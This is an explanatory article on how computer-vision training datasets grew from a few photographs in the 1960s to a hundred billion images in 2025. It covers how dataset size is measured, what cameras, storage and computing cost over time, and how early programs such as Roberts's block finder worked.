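# The growth of training data in computer vision since the 1960s, and its use in forecasting AI progress

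## Training images, how they are counted, and the forecasting question

Computer vision is the part of computer science that deals with programs for interpreting images, such as those that read a postcode off an envelope, find a tumour in a scan or tell a tree from a car. Nearly all such programs now learn their task from example images, and the number of examples has grown. In the early 1960s a researcher might have had one or a few digitised photographs. By 2012 researchers commonly used a collection of about one million images. In 2025 Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained networks on one hundred billion in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*.

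The growth to one hundred billion training images starts with a few photographs that were used only to test a program. *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, Roberts's 1963 doctoral thesis at MIT, described a program that reduced a photograph to a line drawing and then worked out which solid objects could have produced it. Roberts supplied the rules himself and used the photographs to check whether the rules worked. Liu and He (2024) write in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* that when machine learning later reached the field, researchers began to need training images, meaning images from which a program adjusts its own settings.

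Forecasters are interested in this growth because they cannot examine the AI systems of the next decade, but they do have long records of dataset sizes, disk prices and processor prices. Some of these have changed steadily enough to extrapolate. The question is whether extrapolating them helps much in predicting what future systems will be able to do.

### How a program learns from images

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness or colour of one small square, or pixel. A neural network is a long calculation that takes in those numbers and produces an answer, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The calculation contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random, so the first answers are useless. The training program runs an image through the network, compares the answer with the right one, works out how a small change to each parameter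 would affect the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with more images, millions or billions of times.

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers and learns what to look for without being told. *Image recognition*, an explainer from the US National Science Foundation, says that the early layers detect edges and outlines, and later ones combine these into more complex shapes. The number of training images matters because a network will learn any pattern that gives the right answer. If every tree in a small collection stands under a blue sky, the network can use blue sky as a sign of a tree. A larger and more varied collection removes most such coincidences.

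The "right answer" is a label, a statement of what the image shows. Labels are most expensive when people have to look at each picture. People wrote five sentences about every photograph in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and Wang and colleagues blame the cost of such work for the limited size of the early captioned collections. Text already published beside an image on the web costs far less. Wang and colleagues labelled their hundred billion images with the title of the web page and the alt-text, a short description that a page's author can attach to an image for readers who cannot see it. Nobody checks that such text fits the picture. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a working document by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a million Flickr photographs whose owners' captions need not describe anything visible.

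A network can also train without labels. In self-supervised learning, the program might blank out part of an image, have the network predict the missing pixels, and check the prediction against the original. The network doesn't learn the names of things this way, but it can learn them afterwards from comparatively few labels.

That last arrangement is an example of pre-training, a first, general round of training on a large collection before researchers adapt the network to a particular task. According to Liu and He, it became common practice soon after 2012, when researchers discovered that networks trained on ImageNet, then a collection of a million images, had learned features useful for other tasks. This changed the purpose of collecting images. ImageNet had begun as a problem to solve, with a thousand categories to tell apart, but many of the later giant collections don't define a problem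 or even include test images.

A network has to be tested on images it wasn't trained on, because with enough parameters it can memorise its training images. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the standard practice of splitting the data in two, letting model builders use the training part however they like, and ranking their models on the test part. A benchmark is a fixed set of test images with a scoring rule. The usual ImageNet benchmark has 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for evaluation. A network that names 40,000 of those 50,000 correctly has an accuracy of 80% and an error of 20%.

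### What counts as the size of a dataset

The simplest measure is the number of distinct images. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains it with bird photographs: 100 different photos make a dataset of 100, even if the model trains on them several times. But one could just as well count labels, bytes, or the total number of images the network processes in training, including repeats (the "samples seen"), and these measures can give very different results.

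The size of a training dataset depends on what is counted. COCO has 82,783 training images but 413,915 captions, five for each image. Self-supervised training uses no labels, so its dataset has a size of zero when measured in labels. The number of samples seen, which counts repeats, can differ even more from the number of distinct images. Wang and colleagues trained networks on one billion, ten billion and one hundred billion distinct images, and showed each network up to one hundred billion samples in total. At that maximum, each image was seen a hundred times in the smallest dataset and once in the largest. The number of samples seen was therefore the same for all three datasets, even though the largest had a hundred times as many distinct images as the smallest.

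Comparing datasets by their size in bytes can be misleading. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, which comes to about 47 million bytes at one byte per pixel. Howe's teaching notes, *AI2 Vision Notes* (1987), describe a typical image for industrial vision systems as 512 by 512 pixels, also at one byte each, so roughly 180 such images hold as many bytes as MNIST's training set. Two uncompressed colour photographs at 4K resolution (3,840 by 2,160 pixels, three bytes each) hold more, though no one would expect a network to learn as much from them as from 60,000 digits.

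Counting images ignores their resolution, so a 16x16 image with 256 pixels counts the same as a 4K image with about 8.3 million. The larger image surely contains more useful information, but not 32,000 times more, because neighbouring pixels are mostly redundant. Much of the detail may also be discarded before training. Wang and colleagues resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which would leave a 4K photograph with less than 1% of its original pixels. Measuring compressed file size instead accounts for some of this redundancy, but the result depends on the compression method.

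In 2022, Epoch's researchers assembled a database of more than 200 notable machine-learning models and needed a measure of dataset size to plot the growth of their training data. They chose the number of distinct data points, which for image classification means distinct images. For captioning models they count captions, so COCO is recorded as 413,915. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* gives pragmatic reasons for the choice. The measure had to be useful for understanding progress and obtainable without too much effort, and in computer vision the single image seemed the natural unit. Papers usually report how many images were used and seldom how many bytes, so counting images is a sensible way to reconstruct sixty years of history.

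The choice doesn't throw away the information about repeats. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* has a separate entry for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, and gives an approximate formula for it:

training compute ≈ 6 × connections in the network × distinct examples × passes through the data

Training a model for one hundred passes through one billion images takes the same compute as training it for one pass through one hundred billion, because the model processes one hundred billion images in both cases, counting repeats. The second dataset is one hundred times larger, so a forecaster needs to know both dataset size and training compute.

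"ImageNet" usually refers to the benchmark's 1.28 million training images, but the full collection has about 14 million, so confusing the two changes the count by a factor of about eleven. Image counts also can't be meaningfully compared with dataset sizes in other fields, because a billion images and a billion words are measured in different units.

### Orders of magnitude and doubling times

With quantities that run from one to one hundred billion, it is easier to count factors of ten. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten: from one million to ten million is one order, and from one million to one hundred billion is five. Growth rates work the same way. If a quantity grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, it multiplies by 10 to the power *g* every year, and the time it takes to double is

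doubling time in years = log₁₀(2) / *g* ≈ 0.301 / *g*

| Orders of magnitude a year | Multiple after one year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 3 years | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 18 months | 100 |
| 0.4 | 2.51 | 9 months | 10,000 |

The rates in the left-hand column give similar results over one year, but over ten years the top and bottom rows end up a thousandfold apart. Epoch's 2022 estimate for image datasets was close to the top row. A line from ImageNet's 1.28 million images in 2012 to the one hundred billion of 2025 rises by about 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, close to the bottom row. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because Epoch fitted a trend to many notable models, while the line joins a dataset in everyday use to the largest experiment of its kind. But a forecaster who confused the two kinds of trend would make large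 errors within a few years.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its records, gives each entry a 90% range of error. The range extends either way by a factor of 3 (about 0.5 orders of magnitude) for entries rated "confident", 10 (1 order) for "likely" and 31 (about 1.5 orders) for "speculative". If a quantity grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, an error of a factor of 3 is equivalent to misdating a model by five years. Averaging over many models reduces the error, provided that the individual errors are not all in the same direction.

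### From the price of a disk to the abilities of a machine

A forecaster who predicts the abilities of AI systems from hardware prices has to infer dataset size from hardware prices, benchmark accuracy from dataset size, and general ability from benchmark accuracy. Any of these three inferences can fail while the other two hold. If, for illustration, each has an 80% chance of holding and the chances are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A correct final forecast does not show that the reasoning was sound, because an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another. Back-testing each step separately is safer. This means making the forecast with only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what followed.

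Cheaper cameras, disks and processors make larger image collections affordable, and Howe attributed the rapid spread of industrial vision systems in the 1980s almost wholly to the falling cost of computing. But hardware prices alone don't determine dataset size. Cheaper disks don't reduce the hours people spend labelling images, and researchers deliberately keep using old datasets because methods are easier to compare on the same images. About a third of the vision models in Epoch's 2022 database for the years 1998 to 2016 trained on MNIST or ImageNet, even though storage kept getting cheaper. Dataset size can also be forecast without using hardware prices. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected dataset sizes partly from the past growth of datasets and partly from the amount of data that would make the best use of future computing budgets, and only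 the second projection depends on hardware.

The step from dataset size to accuracy relies on the learning curve, the relation between the number of training images and the error on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues give the form that researchers often fit:

error = α*x*⁻ᶜ + ε

Here *x* is the dataset size, α and *c* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and ε is the error floor, the error that would remain however many images one added. Suppose the floor is 20%, the error at one million images is 30%, and *c* is 0.3, so that each tenfold increase in data halves the distance to the floor. The error is then 25% at ten million images, 22.5% at one hundred million and about 21% at a billion. Each further gain requires ten times as many images and is half as large. A forecaster who has only seen the start of such a curve may misjudge the floor. The constants also differ between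 benchmarks. The hundred-billion-image experiment improved results only slightly on several familiar benchmarks, but more on tests with photographs from many parts of the world.

The formula also treats all images as equally useful. Liu and He took a million images from each of three large, varied web collections and trained a network to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 84.7% of the time on images it had not trained on, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a self-supervised network, with only a final layer trained on the names of the collections, reached 78%. If collections differ this recognisably, adding a million images from one need not have the same effect as adding a million from another, and a learning curve measured on one source may not apply to another.

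An ImageNet score is the share of a fixed set of photographs that a network names correctly. It does not measure reasoning, planning or conversation, which forecasters of AI tend to include in general ability. Accuracy can fall even on new photographs of the same sort. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) assembled a new test set from the same source by the same procedure, and a wide range of models lost 11% to 14% in accuracy. They estimated that this loss was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

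*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) added five people to the comparison. On the original images, a network trained on one billion Instagram photographs scored 95.5%, higher than two of the people. On the new images it scored 89.6%, below all five, although its gap to the lowest-scoring person was within the margin of error. No person's score fell by as much as one percentage point.

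## What cameras, storage and computing have cost, 1956 to 2026

To build and use a collection of training images, somebody has to take the pictures, store them and train a model on them. All three have become much cheaper since the 1950s, though at different rates and with long periods when prices fell slowly. The rates below are in orders of magnitude a year, so a fall of 0.3 means the price halves every year.

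### Cameras

In the 1960s, laboratories digitised scenes by scanning printed photographs or by connecting a television camera to a computer. The computer was the expensive part, and Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, puts the computers then available to AI researchers at $10 million each.

Semiconductor companies began selling charge-coupled devices (CCDs), chips that convert light into an electronic signal, in the 1970s. Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera around one in 1975. Its pictures had 10,000 pixels, about thirteen times as many as an MNIST digit. Digital cameras did not become ordinary products until the 1990s. Kodak's first professional model cost about $20,000 in 1991 and took pictures of 1.3 million pixels, or roughly $15,000 per million pixels. Apple's QuickTake 100, a consumer camera, cost $749 in 1994 and had 0.3 million pixels, or about $2,400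 per million. Canon's Digital Rebel cost $899 without a lens in 2003 and had 6.3 million, or about $140 per million.

The price per pixel fell about a hundredfold in the twelve years between Kodak's camera and Canon's, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Both cameras took interchangeable lenses. These are list prices, not adjusted for inflation, and the trend is based on only a handful of products. It is also not very informative after the mid-2000s, when phones came with built-in cameras. Manufacturers now ship billions of image sensors a year at an average price of a few dollars, and phone owners pay nothing extra to take another picture.

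The number of photographs taken is therefore more informative for recent years. Kodak estimated that people took roughly 80 billion in 2000, when most still used film. The market-research firm InfoTrends put the figure for 2017 at about 1.2 trillion, fifteen times as many, which is growth of about 0.07 orders of magnitude a year. The largest training experiment has used 100 billion images, about as many photographs as people took in a month in 2017. Most photographs stay on private phones, so researchers can't simply collect them, but for at least a decade the supply of cameras has not limited dataset size.

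### Storage

The first commercial disk drive, the IBM 350 of 1956, held about five megabytes, according to GetUSB.info's *How Much Memory Prices Have Dropped*. Its price is less certain. StorageNewsletter estimates a purchase price of about $34,000 to $36,000, based on the usual ratio between IBM's sale prices and its rents. IBM cited $50,000 in 2006. StorageNewsletter's estimate works out at roughly $7 million a gigabyte, or about $70 million in 2021 dollars.

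The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years* reproduces a list by Ivan Smith, which gives a price of $300,000 a gigabyte for 1981. That figure falls between two prices in an advertisement for Morrow Designs drives, reproduced by Edwards (2007), in *[ Retro Scan of the Week ] 100 Megabytes*. The advertisement dates from about 1981, judging by the inflation adjustment Edwards applies to its prices. A ten-megabyte drive cost $3,695, or about $370,000 a gigabyte, and a bundle of four larger drives totalling 104 megabytes cost $19,980, or about $190,000 a gigabyte.

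Smith's list continues to 2010. Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* gives the price of an 8-terabyte hard drive as about $200 in September 2025 and $400 a year later.

| Year | Price per gigabyte, in dollars of that year | Average yearly change since the row above, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $7,000,000 | |
| 1981 | $300,000 | −0.05 |
| 1990 | $10,000 | −0.16 |
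| 2000 | $10 | −0.30 |
| 2010 | $0.10 | −0.20 |
| 2025 | $0.025 | −0.04 |
| 2026 | $0.05 | +0.30 |

The price of a gigabyte of storage fell slowly until about 1980 and fastest in the 1990s, when it dropped by a factor of a thousand in ten years. After 2010 it fell slowly again. Adjusting for inflation would barely change this pattern. At 3% a year, inflation would add 0.013 orders of magnitude to the yearly fall, which is trivial for the 1990s but not for the years since 2010.

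The recent slowdown looks more or less sharp depending on which drive is priced. HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation* lists an 8-terabyte drive at $199.27 in late 2018, almost exactly the price Engadget gives for 2025, so by these figures drives of this size had not become cheaper in seven years. Larger drives, however, had become much cheaper per gigabyte. In November 2025 a 26-terabyte external drive was on sale at Amazon for $249.99, slightly under one cent a gigabyte. If that drive is used as the endpoint, the price per gigabyte has fallen by 0.07 orders of magnitude a year since 2010, instead of 0.04. Even the faster rate is only about a quarter of the rate in the 1990s.

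The longest consistent series has the same problem. John McCallum collected disk prices from 1956 onwards, and Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) continues them to 2023 in constant 2020 dollars. McCallum generally recorded the lowest price he could find, but he also included floppy disks, which were cheap to buy but expensive per megabyte. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which extends the series to the present, leaves out the floppies and one multi-disk system that cost four to six times as much per gigabyte as single drives sold in the same months. A price difference that large equals two or three years of falling prices at the pace of the 1990s, and a decade or more at the pace since 2010.

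### Computing

A computer of 2006 did far more work than one of 1966, so comparing their prices doesn't show how the cost of computing changed. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) therefore estimated the cost of a set amount of work, including both the machine and its running expenses. His unit is scaled to hand arithmetic. A person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and eighty seconds to multiply them performs one standard computation per second. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to personal computers. He compared the early machines on little more than addition speed, and later ones with test programs for tasks such as compressing files and playing chess.

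In 2006 dollars, the median machine of the 1960s performed about 30 million standard computations per dollar. The figure was 21 billion for the 1980s and about 7,300 trillion for 2000 to 2006. (Nordhaus's printed table has an apparent misprint for the 1950s, a cost of $76 per million computations, which his own growth rates contradict. The figure should be about 76 cents.)

Between 1945 and 1980 the cost of a computation fell by 37% a year, and after 1980 by 64%. These are logarithmic rates, and dividing them by 2.3 gives 0.16 and 0.28 orders of magnitude a year. A statistical test put the clearest changes in the trend at 1945, when electronic machines arrived, and at 1985. From 1975 to 1985 the cost fell by only 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, and Nordhaus could not establish why. Moravec, who used his own index of computing power, also found an acceleration, from a doubling every two years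 up to the 1970s to one every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

After inflation, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 19% a year between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by about 51% a year over almost the same period. Over 35 years, the first rate makes computers about 700 times cheaper and the second makes computing about 50 million times cheaper. Part of the difference arises because buyers pay for much besides computation. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, but the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The government's index also relied on component prices and didn't measure how fast the machine completed a task. Nordhaus's measure is the relevant one for estimating when a training run becomes affordable.

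Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, shortly before researchers began training networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks these chips using the same Epoch AI data that Ponce plotted. It divides each chip's theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision by its purchase price in 2024 dollars, excluding electricity and cooling. The best GPU of 2008 delivered roughly 500 million operations per second per dollar, and the best of 2022 delivered over 50 billion. This hundredfold gain in fourteen years equals 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, about half of Nordhaus's rate for the decades after 1980. Some of the apparent slowdown may come from the change of measure. Training now commonly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which newer chips process much faster, and a 32-bit series misses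 this gain.

Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips adjusts for numerical precision by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and weights each chip by how much customers spent on it. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (0.17 orders of magnitude) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a forecast extrapolated from the first eighteen months would have missed most of the gain.

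The result is similar over a longer span. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. These figures all use peak performance from specification sheets, and training programs get less in practice. Buyers also pay different prices for comparable hardware. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit.

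Researchers also don't always get faster computers when prices fall. Moravec observed that budgets for AI research shrank as fast as computing became cheaper. The $10 million machines of the mid-1960s gave way to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. As a result, he argued, a typical AI program had about one million instructions per second available in both 1960 and 1990. Anyone who predicted AI progress over that period from the price of computing would have overestimated researchers' computing power by several orders of magnitude.

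### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory and storage became much more expensive in 2026 because AI data centres wanted more than manufacturers could supply. Prices rose for all three main technologies: DRAM, the working memory a computer uses to run programs; NAND flash, the chips inside solid-state drives (SSDs); and hard drives, which store data on spinning disks.

DRAM prices rose first. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported that the research firm TrendForce forecast a 45% to 50% increase in contract prices for the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce (2026) raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 to between 90% and 95%. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further 58% to 63% for the second quarter, and its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*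 (2026) another 13% to 18% for the third. Compounded, the midpoints of these forecasts imply that prices rose to about 5.3 times their starting level in a year.

Sales figures roughly support those forecasts. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per unit shipped had therefore risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

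Flash memory prices rose almost as much. The contract price of a 256-gigabyte SSD rose 303%, from $33.30 in the third quarter of 2025 to $134.20 a year later, according to *SSD на 256 ГБ за год подорожал в 4 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Retail prices had risen less by then, probably because shops and computer makers still had older stock.

Hard drives matter most for large image collections because they are the cheapest way to keep data that a program doesn't need instantly. They contain almost no flash storage chips, but data centres buy them in bulk, and customers who could no longer afford SSDs turned to them as well. The German publication ComputerBase tracks the prices of popular models, which in September 2026 were 134% higher on average than a year before, according to 24tv.ua's *Цены на накопители будут расти еще год*. One 18-terabyte Toshiba model had gone from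 €288 to €858. Engadget's examples, priced in dollars, had doubled. Prices had already risen by an average of 46% between September 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent*.

In the 1990s, a doubling of drive prices would have reversed one year of declines. At the pace of decline since 2010, it reverses four to eight years, depending on whether one uses the price of a typical drive or the cheapest. The fourfold rise in SSD prices is equivalent to two doublings.

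24tv.ua reports that SSD prices may start to fall in the second half of 2027, but that hard drives will probably stay expensive until at least 2028 because cloud companies have already reserved much of the output. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* forecasts that the shortage of memory chips will last at least until new factories open in 2028. Epoch's series for AI chips stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include any later effect of higher memory prices on those chips.

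### When each dataset became affordable

The table below estimates what it would have cost to store three well-known sizes of dataset at different dates. MNIST's 60,000 training digits take 47 megabytes. The table assumes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the resolution at which Wang and colleagues trained their networks. At three bytes per pixel, each photograph takes about 150 kilobytes without compression. The prices per gigabyte are $300,000 for 1981, $10,000 for 1990, $0.15 for 2009 (interpolated between Smith's figures for 2004 and 2010) and $0.05 for 2026. Costs are in each year's dollars and cover only the disks, not servers or backup copies.

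| Dataset | Size | 1981 | 1990 | 2009 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 47 megabytes | $14,000 | $470 | under 1 cent | under 1 cent |
| 1.2 million photographs | 181 gigabytes | $54 million | $1.8 million | $27 | $9 |
| 5 billion images | 753 terabytes | $226 billion | $7.5 billion | $113,000 | $38,000 |

To be in 2021 dollars, the figures in the 1981 column should be about three times as high, and those in the 1990 column about twice as high. The costs also depend on the assumed file size. HumanProgress assumes 500 photographs per gigabyte, or two megabytes each, which is about thirteen times the size assumed here. At that size, storing the five billion images would cost $500,000 in 2026.

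An estimate published in January 2022 puts the cost of storing MNIST in 1981 at $4,000 in 2021 dollars, assuming a price of over $100,000 a gigabyte. The arithmetic is sound, since 47 megabytes at $100,000 a gigabyte comes to $4,700, but the price is too low. The drives that Morrow Designs advertised cost about $570,000 to $1.1 million a gigabyte in 2021 dollars, which would put MNIST at $27,000 to $52,000. The same estimate gives $9,000 a gigabyte for 1990, less than half of Smith's figure after inflation. These corrections strengthen the estimate's main point, that storage alone made such a dataset a serious expense in 1981 but a trivial one by the late 1990s. At Smith's 1997 price of $100 a gigabyte, storing MNIST would have cost less than $5.

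Suppose a laboratory had $100,000 to spend on disks. It could have stored MNIST's 60,000 digits by 1981 at the latest, at least seventeen years before the dataset appeared in 1998. It could have stored 1.2 million photographs from about 1995, about fourteen years before ImageNet appeared in 2009. It could have stored five billion images from about 2009, about thirteen years before the non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a collection of that size, in 2022.

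A budget of $10,000 changes the dates by different amounts. It would have covered storage for the digits by about 1982 and the photographs by about 1998, sixteen and eleven years before those collections were released. Storing five billion images would still have cost $19,000 at the typical price of 2025, and came under $10,000 only with bargains such as that November's 26-terabyte drive. LAION was able to release its collection three years earlier partly because it distributed captions and web addresses and left users to download and store the pictures themselves.

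A laboratory's budget matters more when disk prices fall slowly. In the 1990s, a laboratory with ten times the budget of another could buy the same storage about three years earlier. At the rate prices fell from 2010 to 2025, the lead would be at least fourteen years. Anyone using disk prices to forecast when the next large collection will appear now also needs to know who might pay for it.

Computing probably became affordable several years after storage did. Training a network with one billion connections on one hundred passes through 1.2 million photographs takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the formula in Epoch's database guide. Nordhaus gives a rough conversion of 475 standard computations for each such operation. At his median costs, the training run would have cost about $16 billion in the 1980s, $7 million in the 1990s and $47,000 between 2000 and 2006, all in 2006 dollars. By 2008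 a single $1,000 graphics card could in theory have finished it in seventeen days, although no program runs at a card's peak speed for that long. The conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but the cost probably fell to $100,000 around 2002. Counting from then shortens the wait for ImageNet from fourteen years to about seven.

Hardware prices don't explain those seven years. Somebody had to decide that a million labelled photographs were worth having, find them on the web and pay people to check what they showed. A forecaster in 1990 could have extrapolated disk and processor prices to estimate roughly when such a collection would become affordable, but could not have known whether anyone would build it then or fifteen years later.

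## 1957 to 1979: programs built around a handful of images

In 1957 Russell Kirsch and his colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards had to build their own scanner to put a photograph into the bureau's computer, SEAC. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the picture turned on a drum, a mask divided it into small squares, and a light detector measured the reflection from each one. Each square became a pixel, recorded as a single bit for black or white.

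The first picture showed Kirsch's three-month-old son. It measured 176 pixels on a side, according to NIST, the bureau's successor. Its 30,976 bits, slightly under four kilobytes, are about as much data as five MNIST digits, and SEAC's memory had no room for a larger picture. TechSpot reports that reading a picture into memory took 25 seconds or less, so the bureau could in principle have scanned a thousand photographs in about seven hours, not counting the time to mount them. No program learned from Kirsch's photograph or had to recognise what it showed.

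Throughout the 1960s, researchers who wrote programs to interpret photographs of solid objects generally had only a few images each. But programs that read characters or compared faces already used hundreds of images, and a few projects had about two thousand.

### Characters on punched cards

In about 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner for studying character recognition. They asked 50 people to print the 26 letters and ten digits, and stored the resulting 1,800 images on punched cards. Each image had only 12 by 12 black or white pixels, so the whole collection took 259,200 bits, about eight times as many as Kirsch's single photograph. Characters were a practical subject partly because they remain more or less legible at such a small size.

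Highleyman used the characters to compare recognition methods and sent copies to other laboratories. VisionBib's bibliography *Roman Alphabet* lists his description of the data, published in March 1963. Ben Recht, who led the 2019 retest of ImageNet models, calls the collection the first benchmark dataset in machine learning. Woodrow Bledsoe, a mathematician at Sandia Laboratories, trained a program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. It got about 60% of the test characters wrong, compared with 97% for random guessing. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation split the data the same way and reduced the error to about 42%. Both men trained on the same 1,440 images, so the improvement came from Chow's method, not from more data.

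In 1968 John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) reached an error rate of about 32% on Highleyman's characters. People misread about 16% of the same small images, so part of the error came from image quality.

Other researchers collected their own characters. Nilsson (2010) describes a program that Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser published in 1960. It learned to recognize ten hand-printed letters from 330 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Selfridge and Neisser chose 28 features for it to measure, such as whether the shape had a hollow facing south. The program counted how often each feature occurred with each letter, and used these frequencies to weight the features when identifying a new character. On new characters, it made about 10% fewer correct identifications than human readers.

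Banks could read characters by machine without large collections of examples because they printed cheques in a special magnetic typeface, in which every 7 had almost the same shape. Munson (1968), in *Experiments in the recognition of hand-printed text*, describes reading machine-printed text as already a commercial reality, while hand-printed text was still a research problem after at least thirteen years of published work.

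### How Roberts's program found blocks in a photograph

The program in Roberts's 1963 thesis worked out the three-dimensional position of every block in a photograph. To make its line drawing, it first searched for edges, places where the brightness changes sharply. For each two-by-two group of pixels, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, it calculated

edge strength = √((*a* − *d*)² + (*b* − *c*)²)

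The result is zero where the brightness is uniform and large where an edge crosses the group. The program then linked neighbouring edge points and fitted straight lines to them.

Roberts supplied three models for interpreting the drawing: a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism. The program could stretch a model along each of its axes, rotate it, move it, and join it to another model face to face. Mackworth (1975), in *How to See a Simple World*, sets out the procedure in detail:

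1. The program searches the drawing for convex shapes with three, four or six sides, because the faces of the models have these numbers of sides. It looks for three such shapes around one corner. If there are none, it looks for two that share a line, then for one with an extra line leaving a corner, and finally for any point with three lines coming from it.
2. It tries the cube, the wedge and the prism, in that order, until it finds a model with a matching arrangement of faces and lines. It then pairs the corners of the model with corners in the drawing.
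3. It calculates the stretching, rotation and position that bring the paired corners as close together as possible. If the remaining mismatch is too large, it rejects the model and goes back to searching.
4. If the model fits, the program removes the lines that the model accounts for and starts again with the rest of the drawing.
5. It works out the distance from the camera by assuming that the object rests on the ground.

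The matrix *R* turns the model into an object in the scene, and the matrix *P* turns the object into a picture. The program estimates their product, *H* = *RP*. Roberts knew *P* from the position of the camera, so he could calculate *R* from *H*.

The fit requires very little information. Stretching, rotation and position take three numbers each, nine in all. One of the nine cannot come from the picture alone, because a block that is twice as large and twice as far away looks the same, so eight unknowns remain. Each pair of corners supplies two equations, one for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical, so four pairs can be enough, the same minimum that Mackworth gives.

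All of these numbers come from the photograph the program is interpreting. Roberts needed no training images because he could write down the geometry of how a cube looks from different directions, which a network would have needed many examples to learn.

Roberts's program could fail on simple objects he had not foreseen. Mackworth describes a wedge on top of a rectangular block in which the program finds nothing, because every model that passes the search fails the fit. With another object, the program removes a block from the wrong place and cannot interpret what remains, because it always tries the cube before the wedge. Roberts chose that order so that the program would not split a cube into two wedges. Mackworth found most of these faults by reading published descriptions of the programs, not by running them. A larger set of test photographs might have exposed the faults sooner, but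 somebody would still have had to rewrite the rules.

### From photographs to line drawings

On 7 July 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT circulated *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a plan for the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". This was more modest than later retellings, in which MIT expected students to solve computer vision in one summer. By the end of July the programs were to separate non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders from a plain background. In August the group would move on to cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups.

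The memo divides the work among about a dozen people. Some would write programs to measure colour and texture, and others to trace boundaries or describe curves, but nobody had the job of collecting example pictures. The system would name an object by comparing the programs' descriptions of it with stored ones. A cylinder, for example, has one face with a smooth convex outline and another with two straight sides and two curved ones.

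The project's pictures came from an electronic camera that was connected to the computer and recorded the brightness of the scene through three colour filters. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* reports that the laboratory's computer could direct such cameras to any part of the scene. A program could therefore take a rough view first and then a detailed view of a single region, as Papert planned. Because the objects were still on the table, there was less need to store pictures.

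Some of the work that followed used no photographs. Adolfo Guzman's 1968 program SEE took line drawings as input and grouped their regions into separate objects, using rules about the corners where lines meet. Mackworth writes that the program developed through a search for counter-examples, drawings that broke the old rules and suggested new ones. Guzman was revising the rules by hand in response to examples, much as a training program adjusts its settings automatically.

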